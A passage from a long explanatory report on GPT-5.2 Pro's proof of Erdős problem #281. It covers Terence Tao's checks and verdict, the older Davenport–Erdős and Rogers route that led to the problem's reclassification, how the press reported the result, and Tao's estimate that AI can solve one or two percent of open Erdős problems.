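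Okonkwo reports that Tao recognised the argument as a variant of the Furstenberg correspondence principle, a standard way of translating questions about the density of sets of integers into questions about measures. Usually, one constructs a space with a measure from a set of integers. For #281 the space is already given, and the work is to get back to the integers by finding a single good starting point y. This is probably why, as Tao described it, GPT-5.2 Pro's argument relied more heavily on Birkhoff's theorem than such arguments normally do.

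### One k for every choice

At this point the finite stages shrink to 0 for each choice separately, but they might shrink far more slowly for some choices than for others. If the delay had no limit, no single k would work for every choice.

Dini's theorem rules this out. If continuous functions on a compact space decrease to zero at every point, they do so uniformly, so for any ε > 0 they are all below ε everywhere from some stage onwards. In #281 the points are the possible choices a, and the k-th function maps a to the density of Uₖ(a). The functions decrease because each new class can only remove integers. They are continuous because the k-th function depends on only the first k classes. The space is compact because each modulus offers only finitely many classes.

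The same argument works without topology. Call a choice of the first k classes bad if it leaves a density of at least ε uncovered, and suppose there is a bad choice for every k. These choices form a tree with one level for each modulus, which is connected because removing the last class from a bad choice leaves another bad choice. The tree is infinite, but each branching point has finitely many branches, so it has an infinite path. That path gives an infinite choice of classes that leaves at least ε uncovered at every stage, which the previous step showed is impossible.

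The answer to #281 is therefore yes. DeepSeek's proof contained essentially the same compactness argument and would have been correct if it had used the shift by y instead of its false claim about densities. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof shows that a suitable k exists but does not estimate how many moduli a given ε requires.

### Tao's version

According to Okonkwo, Tao checked the argument by translating it into combinatorial language and replacing Birkhoff's theorem with the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality. The inequality goes back to Hardy and Littlewood (1930). The version useful for #281 is the one for whole numbers, which Hardy and Littlewood treated as a preliminary to a continuous version, as Casselman (2020) explains in *The Hardy-Littlewood maximal inequality (discrete version)*.

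Let D be a periodic set of integers with density η. Call an integer x a bad start if, for some length N, more than a fraction λ of the integers x, x+1, …, x+N−1 are in D. The inequality bounds the density of bad starts by η/λ. For example, if D contains 1 percent of the integers, at most a tenth of all integers begin a stretch in which D makes up more than 10 percent.

This form of the inequality has a short proof. Working from left to right, we mark the crowded stretch that begins at the first bad start, then the one that begins at the next bad start after that stretch ends, and so on. The marked stretches do not overlap, and together they contain every bad start. More than a share λ of each belongs to D, so if they filled more than η/λ of the line, D would have density greater than η.

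To apply this to #281, suppose again that for one choice of classes, the density left after each stage is at least δ > 0 and converges to δ. Late stages then remove very little, so one can group the stages after some point into blocks that each remove as little density as one likes.

A block may still remove a large share of the integers near a particular integer. With the powers of 3, the worst place is around 0, where every integer is eventually removed. The inequality shows that most other places are better. An integer is a good start for the first block if that block removes at most a share δ/4 of every stretch beginning there. For the second block the limit is δ/8, for the third δ/16, and so on. If the blocks remove small enough densities, the bad starts for all of them together have density at most 1/2. So for any finite number of blocks, some integer x is a good start for every one.

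Shifting the classes so that x moves to 0 gives a new choice of classes. As the number of blocks grows, x may change, but each modulus has only finitely many classes, so there is a single limiting choice that works for all the blocks. In that choice, a share of at least about δ of a long stretch starting at 0 is uncovered before the blocks are applied, and the blocks together remove at most δ/4 + δ/8 + δ/16 + … = δ/2. At least about δ/2 therefore stays uncovered, which again contradicts the hypothesis.

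This argument uses only ordinary integers and finite stretches of them, and the limiting choice replaces the profinite integer y. The resemblance reflects a known link between the Hardy–Littlewood and ergodic maximal theorems. *New proofs for the maximal ergodic theorem and the Hardy-Littlewood maximal theorem* (Jones, 1983) uses one idea to prove both the Hardy–Littlewood result and the maximal ergodic theorem, a standard ingredient in proofs of Birkhoff's theorem. Tao's graduate lecture notes, *254a lecture 9 ergodicity* (2008), include an exercise on deducing a maximal inequality for measure-preserving systems from one for the integers. His version of the proof of #281 therefore checks GPT-5.2 Pro's reasoning in different terms, but it follows the same plan.

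### A doubtful step and the checks

Other people checked the proof with AI. Okonkwo reports that Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, found it correct. Another researcher ran GPT-5.2 Pro on it repeatedly, and the model flagged only one gap, in the second step. It suggested using Fatou's lemma, a basic result about averages and limits, to avoid the problem.

Tao, who had just taught a graduate course on the subject, objected that Fatou's lemma seemed to give an inequality in the wrong direction. The lemma states that the average of the lower limit of a sequence of nonnegative functions is at most the lower limit of their averages. For each N, let f(N, y) be the share of y+1, …, y+N that lies in V(a). Its average over all y is δ, because adding a fixed number does not change the measure. The proof needs some y for which this share does not tend to 0 as N grows. Applied directly, the lemma shows only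 that the average of the share's lower limit is at most δ, which would be true even if the share tended to 0 for every y.

Further checking showed that the suggestion was to apply the lemma to the complement, the share of y+1, …, y+N outside V(a). These shares average 1 − δ, so by the lemma their lower limit is at most 1 − δ on average. The upper limit of f(N, y) is therefore at least δ on average. Hence there is some y for which the uncovered share is about δ or more for arbitrarily large N, so the corresponding uncovered set does not have density 0.

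With this repair, the proof doesn't need Birkhoff's theorem, which says that the share converges to δ for almost every y. The contradiction needs only one y for which the share doesn't tend to zero. The original route through Birkhoff's theorem is also valid, so the slip was in the first wording of the suggestion and didn't affect the solution to #281. Mistakes about the direction of a limit are easy to make in this kind of argument, and Tao was impressed more by their absence from GPT-5.2 Pro's proof than by its method.

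GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of #281 appeared in prose, and people first judged it by reading it. Barreto, by contrast, announced the proof of #728 in Lean. Aristotle can work from a prose proof, and an employee of Harmonic, which makes it, said in an online discussion that a successful translation into Lean is strong evidence that the English version was sound.

The formal statement still has to match the original question, and for #281 it would be easy to get this wrong. A Lean version has to define the density of U(a) by counting the ordinary integers that survive the whole infinite list. Someone might instead use the limit of the densities of the finite stages, which looks equivalent and is simpler to handle. The hypothesis would then be that the densities of the finite stages tend to 0 for every choice, and Dini's theorem alone would finish the proof. Lean's kernel would accept the result, but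 the theorem would be much easier than the one Erdős and Graham asked for.

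## Tao's verdict of 17 January

Tao assessed GPT-5.2 Pro's proof in comments on the #281 thread of Bloom's site, where readers already knew how his wiki was organised. The press quoted the phrase "perhaps the most unambiguous instance", which came from a bracketed aside about where he was filing the result. He wrote more about the mistakes the model had avoided and why the problem had stayed open, but few people repeated those points.

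### The comments in order

Tao began with "Very nice!" and called the method a variation on a standard one. He wrote that "the avoidance of errors" impressed him more. He then placed the proof on the wiki as a Section 1 result, adding in brackets, "perhaps the most unambiguous instance of such, to date".

Somani also announced the result on X, in a post whose number encodes a time of 01:17 UTC on 18 January. That was 5:17 p.m. on 17 January in California, where Tao works. Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Solves Open Erdős Problem #281* (2026) cites the post as its source for Tao's phrase, so Tao had probably filed the result by the time Somani posted.

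In another comment, about the problem's difficulty, Tao mentions both Birkhoff's theorem, which GPT-5.2 Pro used, and the Hardy–Littlewood inequality, which he used in his own version of the proof. He must therefore have worked out that version before writing the comment. He probably wrote it before anyone found the older route to the result, because he treats the usual methods for covering systems as irrelevant to #281, and the older route depends on a theorem about congruence classes.

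### What "such" refers to

"Such" means a Section 1 result, which is an AI result on a problem that people believed to be open. Tao was ranking #281 by how clearly it belonged in that category, not by its importance or difficulty. An AI answer to an easy question that nobody had bothered to work on could be an equally unambiguous Section 1 result, as long as the question was clear and there was a full record of the conversation.

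Tao also qualified the statement with "perhaps" and "to date". According to The Decoder, the first autonomous solution that he confirmed dates from 4 January, so he was comparing #281 with autonomous solutions from at most the previous two weeks.

Tao had reason to care about ambiguity. In his thread on #728, he had noted that for most of the Erdős problems AI had previously solved, someone later found a solution in the literature. His announcement of #728 had needed several qualifications, most of which did not apply to #281.

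| | #728 | #281 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on the site | Faulty; forum members reconstructed the question | Definite from the start |
| AI systems | GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Attempts | Two, with feedback after the first | One |
| Evidence about human input | Mostly Barreto's account of his prompts | A shared conversation |
| Precedents known at the time of Tao's verdict | Similar results with similar proofs | None |
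| Form of the proof | Lean, then prose | Prose |

The last row favours #728, because a computer had checked every step of that proof.

A single prompt and a single reply also make it easier to say what the AI contributed. Quanta Magazine describes Price's more elaborate routine, in which he asks a chatbot for a solution, gives the answer to a fresh instance to check, and repeats this until he has something that looks workable. All the mathematics may still come from the model, but Price decides when to continue and which answer to keep. Somani made no such decisions in the conversation he shared.

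### The mistakes Tao expected

Tao was thinking of errors in exchanging limits or quantifiers, which he called the main pitfall in this problem. Quantifiers are phrases such as "for every" and "there is", and exchanging them can turn a true statement into a false one. For every whole number there is a larger one, but there is no whole number larger than all the others.

A model could make a quantifier error in #281 by skipping the compactness argument that gives a single k that works for every choice of classes. It could also make an error with limits, as DeepSeek's model did.

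Both mistakes are hard to spot because they shorten a proof and leave each sentence sounding reasonable. An expert has to notice that a step is missing, and Claude Opus failed to notice this in DeepSeek's proof.

Tao thought, from experience, that previous generations of language models "would almost certainly have fumbled these delicate issues". DeepSeek's failure is consistent with his view, but it was one attempt by another company's model, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI's models had improved. A mathematics postdoc in an online discussion of #281 similarly found that GPT-5.2 made things up rarely enough that one no longer had to assume every solution hid a mistake, and that it usually admitted an error when someone pointed it out. In the postdoc's experience, Gemini 3 tended to omit steps or invent theorems when it was stuck. Another participant reported getting many wrong solutions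 from language models, some of them subtly wrong, stated with full confidence.

Avoiding errors largely determines whether mathematicians can use a model's proofs. If most of the proofs contain a subtle mistake, an expert has to read each one closely and usually wastes the time. Price told Quanta Magazine that he doesn't understand enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, so he depends on Barreto to find mathematicians willing to check them. Bloom complained to the magazine about 100- to 200-page papers that no human was ever going to read, in which an AI had written the proof, checked it and drafted the text. Tao, by contrast, could give a verdict on the #281 proof the day Somani posted it.

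### How hard Tao thought the problem was

Tao judged #281 to be "safely within reach of a competent combinatorial ergodic theorist". Ergodic theory studies how points move in the long run under a rule that preserves a measure, and combinatorial ergodic theorists use it to prove facts about sets of integers. Tao added that it would take such a person some thought to work out exactly how to transfer the problem to ergodic theory. GPT-5.2 Pro made the transfer using the profinite integers.

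Tao thought the problem had nevertheless stayed open because of "a mismatch of tools". The key was some version of either Birkhoff's theorem or the Hardy–Littlewood inequality. Both were about fifty years old when Erdős and Graham posed the question in 1980. Tao was sure they knew of both results but thought they would not instinctively have used either on a problem like this. They were very familiar with covering-system methods, which looked relevant, and this could have misled them into thinking the problem was harder than it was.

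Tao suspected that the same thing had happened to later readers. The people who had looked at #281 seemed to him mainly experts in covering congruences and in probabilistic combinatorics, which uses random choices to prove that certain arrangements exist. He wrote that these were "not quite the right qualifications" for the problem.

This plausibly explains how a moderately difficult question could remain on a list for 45 years, but part of it is guesswork. There is no record of everyone who tried #281 or how long they spent on it, and Tao wrote only that "it seems" they came from those fields. He also judged the difficulty after reading a solution, when he already knew that ergodic theory worked. Someone starting from the problem's page would first have had to think of trying it. An ergodic theorist might have solved #281 quickly if a colleague had shown it to them, but might never have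 come across it on their own.

The older route further complicates the account, because people working on congruences could have settled the question with a theorem from their own subject. They were unaware of a particular reference and were not in the habit of using ergodic theory.

If Tao is right about the mismatch, #281 was well suited to a language model. GPT-5.2 Pro's training covered many fields, so it was less tied than a specialist to the usual methods for covering systems. One participant in the online discussion asked how the model had found the connection, and nobody could really answer. The finished proof uses ergodic theory, but it doesn't show whether the model chose this approach early on, tried other methods first or had seen something similar in training.

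### Correct, autonomous, new and difficult

Tao's verdict involves separate judgments about whether the proof was correct, whether the AI had found it alone, whether the result was new and how difficult it was. His evidence was stronger for some of these than for others. People who repeated the verdict tended to treat it as one endorsement.

Tao had the best evidence that the solution was correct. He knew the field, read the argument with its likely errors in mind, and redid it with a different main tool. His version followed the same plan, but it tested the steps where he expected problems.

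The shared conversation was also good evidence that the model had worked autonomously. Any earlier failed conversations would affect an estimate of how often the model succeeds, but would not change where the mathematics in this proof came from.

Tao had much less evidence for treating the result as new. Somani had announced that "no prior solutions" had been found, but a search can't rule out an earlier solution, as Barreto and Price had learned with #333. Tao put #281 in Section 1 on the basis of what the search had found by 17 January, and moved it to Section 2 soon afterwards. "Unambiguous" was a fair description of how the model had produced the proof, but too strong for the proof's novelty.

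Tao never presented #281 as especially difficult. He estimated that a competent specialist could have solved it, which suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro did professional-level work on a problem that few suitable specialists had tried. This was still notable in January 2026, but it is a smaller achievement than solving a problem that many such specialists had tried and failed to solve.

### How the verdict spread

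Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, shared the news on X on 18 January. According to Blockchain.News, he wrote that Somani had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve #281, that there were no known prior solutions, and that Tao had called it perhaps the most unambiguous instance of AI solving an open problem. The final phrase is a reasonable gloss on Tao's "such", since most people would not know what a Section 1 result was. But it dropped the reference to a wiki whose entries change as people search the literature, which made the verdict look more final than it was.

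The Blockchain.News summary went further. Where the original statement was that nobody had found a prior solution, the article claimed that the problem had been solved "without any prior human solutions", and it applied Tao's phrase to AI "independently" solving an open problem. It also discussed drug discovery, supply chains and the size of the AI market. It mentioned that human experts need to verify a model's proofs, but left out Tao's view of the difficulty and his point about limits and quantifiers.

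The Decoder was more careful. It reported that earlier proofs might have influenced the model, warned that failed attempts rarely get published, and quoted Tao's description of the new proof as "rather different". Tao used those words to compare GPT-5.2 Pro's argument with the one from the literature, in the comment where he moved #281 to Section 2. The article still presented "most unambiguous instance" as his current opinion and did not mention the move. It noted that successes cluster among the easier problems, but left out his estimate that a competent specialist could have solved this one.

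On 19 January, Hüseynzadə reported that "mathematicians" had confirmed a new solution to an open problem. Tao had confirmed the proof, but a reader could easily think the confirmation also covered the problem's open status. Tao's only evidence that the problem had been open was the failure to find an earlier solution.

Okonkwo covered the older route and Tao's praise for the absence of errors, but she misquoted his famous phrase. Her version, printed in quotation marks, calls #281 the clearest result that is the first of its kind, whereas Tao had called it an instance of a category that already had other members, including #728. Her headline also calls #281 a "45-Year" conjecture, which correctly counts the years since 1980 but suggests decades of failed effort. Tao's explanation, by contrast, was that the people best equipped to solve the problem had probably not been working on it.

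## The older route to the result and the reclassification

The entry for #281 stayed in Section 1 for at most two days. KoishiChan, the forum member who had searched without success for an earlier solution to #728, pointed out that the answer to #281 follows from two results in *Sequences*, a 1966 book by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth. One is a theorem of Claude Ambrose Rogers, which identifies the choice of congruence classes that leaves the most integers uncovered. Tao followed the references for the other and found that Harold Davenport and Erdős had proved it in 1936, 44 years before Erdős and Graham posed the problem.

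Some people in online discussions wrongly took this to mean that Erdős had published the solution himself. The 1936 theorem covers one particular choice of classes, while #281 concerns all of them, and getting from one to the other requires Rogers' theorem.

### The Davenport–Erdős theorem

Suppose we choose the class 0 for every modulus, so the covered integers are those divisible by at least one of n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on. Let dₖ be the density of the integers divisible by at least one of the first k moduli. As k grows, dₖ never decreases and never exceeds 1, so it approaches a limit d. One would expect the set of all covered integers to have density d.

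Abram Besicovitch had shown shortly before 1936 that the multiples of an infinite set of moduli may have no density. For example, let the moduli be all the integers from N+1 to 2N, for each N in an infinite, very widely spaced sequence. Early work of Erdős implies that when N is large, the multiples of the moduli in such a block have a tiny density, so we can space the blocks to keep d below 1 percent. But the moduli in a block make up half of the integers up to 2N. The share of multiples among the integers from 1 to x therefore rises to at least a half at the end of every block, then falls back before the next one.

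The lower density is the lowest value that this share keeps returning close to as x grows. Davenport and Erdős proved in *On sequences of positive integers* (1936) that the lower density of the multiples always equals d.

This is enough for #281. If the zero choice leaves a set of density 0, the multiples have density 1. Their lower density is therefore also 1, so d = 1, and the density left by the first k moduli, 1 − dₖ, tends to 0. This step from the whole list to its finite stages is always valid for the zero choice, although the example with powers of 3 showed that it can fail for other choices of classes.

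Half of the theorem is easy. The multiples of the whole list include the multiples of the first k moduli, so the lower density of the full set of multiples is at least dₖ for every k, and hence at least d.

For the other half, Davenport and Erdős gave the integers unequal weights. They did not use the language of probability, but their weighting amounts to picking a positive integer m at random with probability proportional to 1/mˢ, where s is slightly more than 1. (With s = 1 the weights would have an infinite sum.) The chance of picking an even number is 1/2ˢ, which is about 0.47 when s = 1.1 and approaches 1/2 as s falls towards 1.

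With these weights, the powers of different primes that divide m are independent, and they tend to be larger when s is smaller. So as s falls towards 1, the probability that m is a multiple of one of the first k moduli rises towards dₖ. For any s above 1, this probability is therefore at most dₖ, and so at most d. The probability for the whole list is the limit of these probabilities as k grows, so it is also at most d.

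Now suppose the lower density were greater than d. Then for some δ > 0 and some N, multiples would make up at least a share d + δ of the integers from 1 to n whenever n > N. Since the weights decrease steadily, we can pick m by first picking n at random, by a suitable rule, and then choosing m uniformly from 1 to n. As s approaches 1, n almost certainly exceeds N, so the chance of picking a multiple is at least about d + δ. But this chance is at most d, which is a contradiction.

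GPT-5.2 Pro's proof uses the profinite integers so that an element can be chosen uniformly at random. Davenport and Erdős instead worked with a non-uniform random choice from the ordinary integers.

Their paper also proves that the multiples always have a "logarithmic density", in which each integer m counts with weight 1/m, and that this density also equals d. The proof uses a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood, though not their maximal inequality, which appears in Tao's version of the #281 proof. Davenport and Erdős later found this argument "somewhat indirect", and in 1951 they gave an elementary one in a second paper with the same title, *On Sequences of Positive Integers*.

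The 1951 proof starts with numbers m built only from the first few primes, again with weight 1/m. If the only prime is 2, the numbers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with total weight 2. The multiples of 4 among them have weight 1/2, a quarter of the total, which matches their density among all integers. As more primes are included, the share of the weight belonging to multiples of the moduli rises to d. Davenport and Erdős then show that the multiples missed at any stage add to the logarithmic density at most a constant times the gap between that stage's share and d.

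### Rogers' theorem

Rogers' theorem deals with the other choices of classes. For any finite list of moduli, choosing the class 0 for every modulus leaves the largest possible uncovered density.

With the moduli 2 and 4, the zero choice leaves all the odd numbers, a density of 1/2, because every multiple of 4 is already even. Choosing 0 mod 2 and 1 mod 4 instead leaves only the class 3 mod 4, with density 1/4. The zero classes overlap as much as possible, so they cover the least. For the moduli 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, the zero choice leaves a third of all integers, and by the theorem no other choice leaves more.

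Tao gave a proof in a blog post of 19 January, *Rogers' theorem on sieving*. The proof uses symmetrisation, which means changing the classes step by step into a more regular arrangement while checking that the covered part never grows.

For example, with the moduli 4 and 6, the pattern repeats every 12 integers. We can place the 12 remainders in a grid, with a row for each remainder on division by 3 and a column for each remainder on division by 4. A class mod 4 fills one column, which has three cells. A class mod 6 fills two cells in a single row, either those in the even columns or those in the odd ones. The classes 0 mod 4 and 0 mod 6 share one cell, so together they cover 4 of the 12 remainders and leave a density of 2/3 uncovered. The classes 0 mod 4 and 1 mod 6 share no cells, so they cover 5 remainders and leave 7/12.

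For a general list, we deal with one prime p at a time. We write L, the least common multiple of the moduli, as a power of p times a factor that p does not divide. Each remainder modulo that factor gives a row, with one cell for each remainder modulo the power of p. Within any row, each congruence class in the list is either absent or occupies the cells of a single class modulo some power of p.

Together, the classes in a row cover at least as much as the largest of them does alone. If we change each class's remainder for the power of p to 0, the classes become nested, as the multiples of 8 lie inside the multiples of 4, and together they cover exactly as much as the largest. So the covered part of the row stays the same or shrinks. The change doesn't affect which classes appear in which rows, so this is true of every row at once.

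We repeat this for each remaining prime that divides L. At the end, all the classes are 0 modulo their moduli, and no step has increased the covered density, which proves the theorem.

### The proof of #281 from the two theorems

Under the hypothesis of #281, if we choose the zero class for every modulus, the uncovered integers have density 0. By the Davenport–Erdős theorem, the density left uncovered by the zero classes of the first k moduli therefore tends to 0 as k grows. Given ε > 0, we can choose a k for which this density is less than ε. By Rogers' theorem, any other choice of classes for the same k moduli leaves at most the same density uncovered, so this k works for every choice.

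This proves more than Erdős and Graham asked for. The problem assumes that every choice leaves density 0, but the argument uses this only for the zero choice. The hypothesis of #281 is therefore equivalent to the multiples of the moduli having density 1. Number theorists already called such a list of moduli a "Behrend sequence".

Unlike GPT-5.2 Pro's proof, the argument also gives the smallest k that works, which is the first k for which the zero choice leaves a density of less than ε uncovered. No smaller k works, because the problem requires the bound to hold for the zero choice too.

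However, GPT-5.2 Pro's ergodic proof is more flexible. It still works if one removes two different classes for each modulus instead of one, because shifting such a choice gives another choice of the same kind. The older route doesn't apply directly, since two different classes with the same modulus can't both be 0.

### Why nobody had combined them

Bloom remarked that it was strange that people had overlooked this argument. This is partly because Rogers' theorem is obscure. Rogers never published it, and Halberstam and Roth, who prove it on pages 242 to 244 of their book, describe it in a footnote as "unpublished; communicated to the authors by Professor Rogers". They use it mainly to simplify the proof of another theorem of Erdős. Tao had not heard of it before KoishiChan's comment, and he could find only three later works that cite it, from 1996, 2007 and 2008.

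The 2007 paper, *Sieving by large integers and covering systems of congruences*, proves Erdős and Graham's other conjecture about uncovered density. In the introduction, Filaseta, Ford, Pomerance and two colleagues state Rogers' theorem and thank Gérald Tenenbaum, a French number theorist, for pointing it out. Tao notes that all five were highly regarded experts on the subject and did not know the theorem until Tenenbaum told them.

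Filaseta and colleagues also had less use for it than someone working on #281 would have had, because they were studying the opposite extreme, choices that leave as little as possible uncovered. The two extremes can differ greatly. If the moduli are all the integers from N to N raised to a power slightly above 1, the zero choice leaves almost everything uncovered, while the best choice leaves a share that tends to 0 as N grows. They also show that a typical choice leaves an uncovered density close to the product of 1 − 1/n over all the moduli n.

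The Davenport–Erdős theorem is much better known, but searching for the words in #281 would not turn it up. The short review in Zentralblatt MATH's *Publications of (and about) Paul Erdös* describes the 1936 paper in terms of integers divisible by at least one member of a sequence. It mentions an application to sequences in which each term divides the next, but does not mention congruence classes or coverings.

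The October 2025 searches succeeded because each answer was already in a paper. Apparently no paper contained the answer to #281, so a person or model had to combine the two theorems, which amounts to solving the problem. This helps explain why Somani could report that nobody had found a prior solution.

Tenenbaum was probably as well qualified as anyone to see the connection, since he knew Rogers' theorem and had written about Behrend sequences with Richard Hall. After Tao emailed him, he speculated that the wording of the problem had changed at some point. If so, #281 would have a milder form of the defect in #728, because the question on the site would be clear but easier than the one Erdős meant. Nobody seems to have produced an original version with different wording.

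Tao thought it more likely that Rogers' theorem had not become widely known. In his blog post he wrote that even Erdős was unaware of it when he posed the problem. On the forum he suggested only that Erdős might not have recalled it while preparing a long paper of open questions. The forum version seems safer, because Halberstam and Roth had used the theorem on Erdős's own work. Erdős and Graham had overlooked the 1977 theorem that settles #333, so a similar lapse here would not be surprising.

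### The move to Section 2

After tracing the 1936 paper, Tao wrote that he was moving #281 to Section 2 of his wiki, "though the new proof is still rather different from the literature proof". The problem could therefore no longer be "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of a Section 1 result. In the blog post he called the new proof "an elegant ergodic theory argument", and he did not retract his comments about the errors GPT-5.2 Pro had avoided.

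Tao's placement of the problem in Section 2 is debatable. That section is for AI solutions with an earlier human solution, and no human had written down a solution to #281. But mathematicians do not usually count a result as new if it follows in a few lines from two theorems in the same book. Tao's choice seems right as a judgment about the theorem, though it may lead readers to expect an old paper containing the answer.

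Google DeepMind's January paper on its search through the Erdős problems gives #281 two incompatible labels. In the text, Feng and colleagues list #281 with #333, #397 and #1026 as the four problems whose AI solutions turned out to be "redundant with the literature", but a table of novel autonomous results also includes #281. Both labels appear in the first version and in the version of 5 February 2026, which adds a footnote saying that the AI's solution is distinct from the one in the literature.

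The footnote probably explains why they kept #281 in the table, but the inconsistency remains. They define an "autonomous resolution" as the first correct solution and an "independent rediscovery" as a correct solution that turns out to have a precedent. Neither definition depends on the method used. They class #397 as a rediscovery and leave it out of the table, so if #281 is redundant, they should leave it out too.

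The word "redundant" also covers different cases. Problem #397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so someone had already set and solved almost the same problem. The answer to #333 needed one theorem and a short construction. The answer to #281 required combining two theorems, one nearly forgotten, and nobody is known to have done so before KoishiChan.

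Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people had long ago found the AI solutions that have no known precedent, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and had not considered them worth publishing. The same could be true of #281. A specialist in Behrend sequences might have thought the answer obvious without knowing that Erdős had asked the question.

### Could the model have absorbed the older argument?

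If nobody had written the older argument down, GPT-5.2 Pro could not have copied it from a single text, but its training data may well have included both theorems the argument uses. The Davenport–Erdős theorem is in textbooks. Tao could not find Rogers' theorem online and thought this might be why AI tools had not learned it, but the freely available paper by Filaseta and colleagues gives it in full, with the page numbers in Halberstam and Roth.

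The model's proof uses neither theorem. It never compares a choice of classes with the zero choice, which is the central idea of the older route, and it gets a single k in a different way. This is good evidence that the model didn't reproduce the older argument in another form.

It is much weaker evidence that the model's own argument was original. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI reproduces something from its training without attribution. A paper or set of lecture notes might contain a similar ergodic argument for a related statement, and the model's argument is a variant of a standard method. Outsiders can't search GPT-5.2 Pro's training data, because OpenAI has not published it, and language models can't reliably report what they were trained on.

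Nobody appears to have reported an earlier ergodic proof of #281, which would be the counterpart of Alon's earlier proof about error-correcting codes. If one were found, the problem would stay in Section 2, but there would be much less reason to credit the model with finding its own method.

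## Why Tao put AI's reach at one or two percent of the open problems

Although GPT-5.2 Pro solved #281, Tao thought it could solve very few of the other 600 or so open problems on Bloom's list. About three days before Somani posted the proof, Tao estimated that one or two percent of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for current AI to solve with minimal human help. On the morning of 17 January he gave much the same figure for how often AI attempts succeed. Reports tend to merge this success rate with his earlier estimate of the share of problems AI could solve.

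### Old problems that few people had tried

Tao's estimate starts from the wide variation in the problems' difficulty. He warns on his wiki that it spans "several orders of magnitude", as The Decoder reported in its article on #728. Some are famous questions that have defeated many specialists. Many others are obscure, including some that are little more than side remarks in Erdős's papers. Either kind may have been open for 50 years, but people may have spent only a few hours in total on an obscure one.

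Bloom made the same point at the end of November 2025, after Aristotle solved the weaker version of #124. He warned people to be careful about calling a problem "open for 30 years", because this suggests 30 years of effort, when mathematicians had forgotten many of the problems, including #124. Drawing on more cases, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure until the website popularised them, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

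In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tao said that people had solved about fifty Erdős problems with AI assistance, and that almost all of these had basically no literature. Erdős had posed such a problem once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried it casually and written nothing down.

That last possibility weakens the argument a little. Mathematicians rarely publish their failures, so a lack of papers doesn't prove a lack of effort. Someone who made real progress on #281 would probably have published it, but someone who spent a month on it and got nowhere would have left no published record.

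### The ranking of 14 January

By 14 January there were enough AI-assisted solutions for Tao to look for a pattern. In a thread that day, he described a tradeoff between how much AI had contributed to a solution and how difficult or novel the solution was. He distinguished four levels.

| What AI contributed | What the solutions were like |
|---|---|
| The whole solution | Short, and mostly a standard technique |
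| A modification of an existing solution by a person or an AI | A partial result made complete, or better parameters |
| Crucial calculations or key steps, in a long exchange with people | Moderately complicated and novel |
| Code, numerical work, references or pictures | Difficult research papers, solved mostly by traditional means |

Tao added that for many of the fully autonomous solutions, people had found a very similar result in the literature, proved by a similar method. The solution to #728 is a good example. Tao wrote the thread before Somani posted the solution to #281, but that solution belongs at the same level because the model worked alone and Tao called its method a variation on a standard one.

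Tao thought the pattern in the ranking was partly a selection effect, according to The Decoder, so the ranking is not purely a measure of what AI can do by itself. Autonomous methods scale well because one person can give a model hundreds of problems in the time it would take to work through a single hard one with it. They therefore suit the long tail of problems, where many solutions are straightforward. On more complex problems, people plan the overall strategy and use the model for particular calculations or steps.

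A second filter is that nobody needs to collaborate with a model on a problem it has solved alone, so the collaborations are mostly on problems that a model could not solve or that nobody expected it to solve. The tradeoff would therefore still appear if the models became much stronger, but with harder problems at every level. Tao needed a number to locate the limit of what AI can do alone, because the ranking only puts the solutions in order of difficulty.

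### A share of problems and a rate of success

In the January thread, Tao estimated that the AI tools of the time could solve one or two percent of the open Erdős problems with little human help. About 600 problems were open, so that is 6 to 12 problems.

In his post of 17 January 2026, Tao gave the figure as a success rate, "only on the level of a percentage point or two". He published the post at 18:41 UTC, more than six hours before Somani announced the solution to #281 on X, and didn't mention that problem in it.

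The two percentages would be equal if someone tried every problem once and the model always solved the ones within its reach. In practice a model can fail on a problem and succeed on the next attempt, so the success rate can be lower than the share of problems within reach. Suppose 12 of 600 problems, or 2 percent, are within reach, and each attempt on one of them has an even chance of success. On a first pass through the list, the model will solve about 6, a success rate of 1 percent. On a second pass through the remaining 594, it will solve about 3 more, a rate of 0.5 percent.

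The success rate also depends on which problems people try. Someone who tries only the easy-looking ones will have a higher rate than someone who works through the whole list with the same model.

A 1 percent success rate also doesn't show how many problems repeated attempts would solve, which matters a great deal to anyone paying for the computing time. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of solving any given problem, 100 passes would solve about 63 percent of them, or 380 out of 600. If instead 1 percent of the problems were easy for the model and the rest impossible, 100 passes would solve 6.

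Tao believed the second. In the same post he wrote that the successes were "overwhelmingly concentrated near the easy end" and were not yet a sign that a problem of median difficulty was anywhere within reach. There was soon some evidence for this. He told Patel that he knew of three separate attempts to run the strongest models on every open problem. They had produced minor observations and some references to existing solutions, but no further solution by AI alone. If the models had a small, independent chance of solving each problem, these attempts would have produced a few more solutions.

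Tao compared the models to machines that can jump two metres, placed in the dark among cliffs of unknown height. They soon find the low cliffs and jump to the top, but they make no progress on the high ones because they are bad at finding a ledge halfway up from which someone else could continue. He expected the next big advance in the models to bring a few more problems within reach.

Tao's estimate of 6 to 12 covers only problems that AI could solve with minimal human help. His larger total of fifty includes collaborations in which people did much of the mathematics, and the total of about 100 that Scientific American reported also includes literature searches.

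### Reporting bias and the database of attempts

The post of 17 January is mainly about reporting bias. Tao pointed out that a person or company whose AI tool makes no progress on an open problem has little incentive to say so, and that a post about a failure is less likely to go viral. If people make 600 attempts and 1 percent succeed, the public hears about 6 solutions and almost nothing about the other 594 attempts. Tao later told Patel that the tools can "buy scale, and you just pick the winners".

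To counter this, he recommended *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a new project by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that records failures as well as successes. The site collects language models' attempts at Erdős problems and at questions from MathOverflow, a website where professional mathematicians ask each other for help. Most of the attempts were by GPT-5.2 Pro, but the site also accepts those by models of comparable strength, such as Google's Gemini Deep Think and Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

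The database's "solved" status means only that the model claimed a solution. The review labels are more informative:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unreviewed | Nobody has reviewed the attempt |
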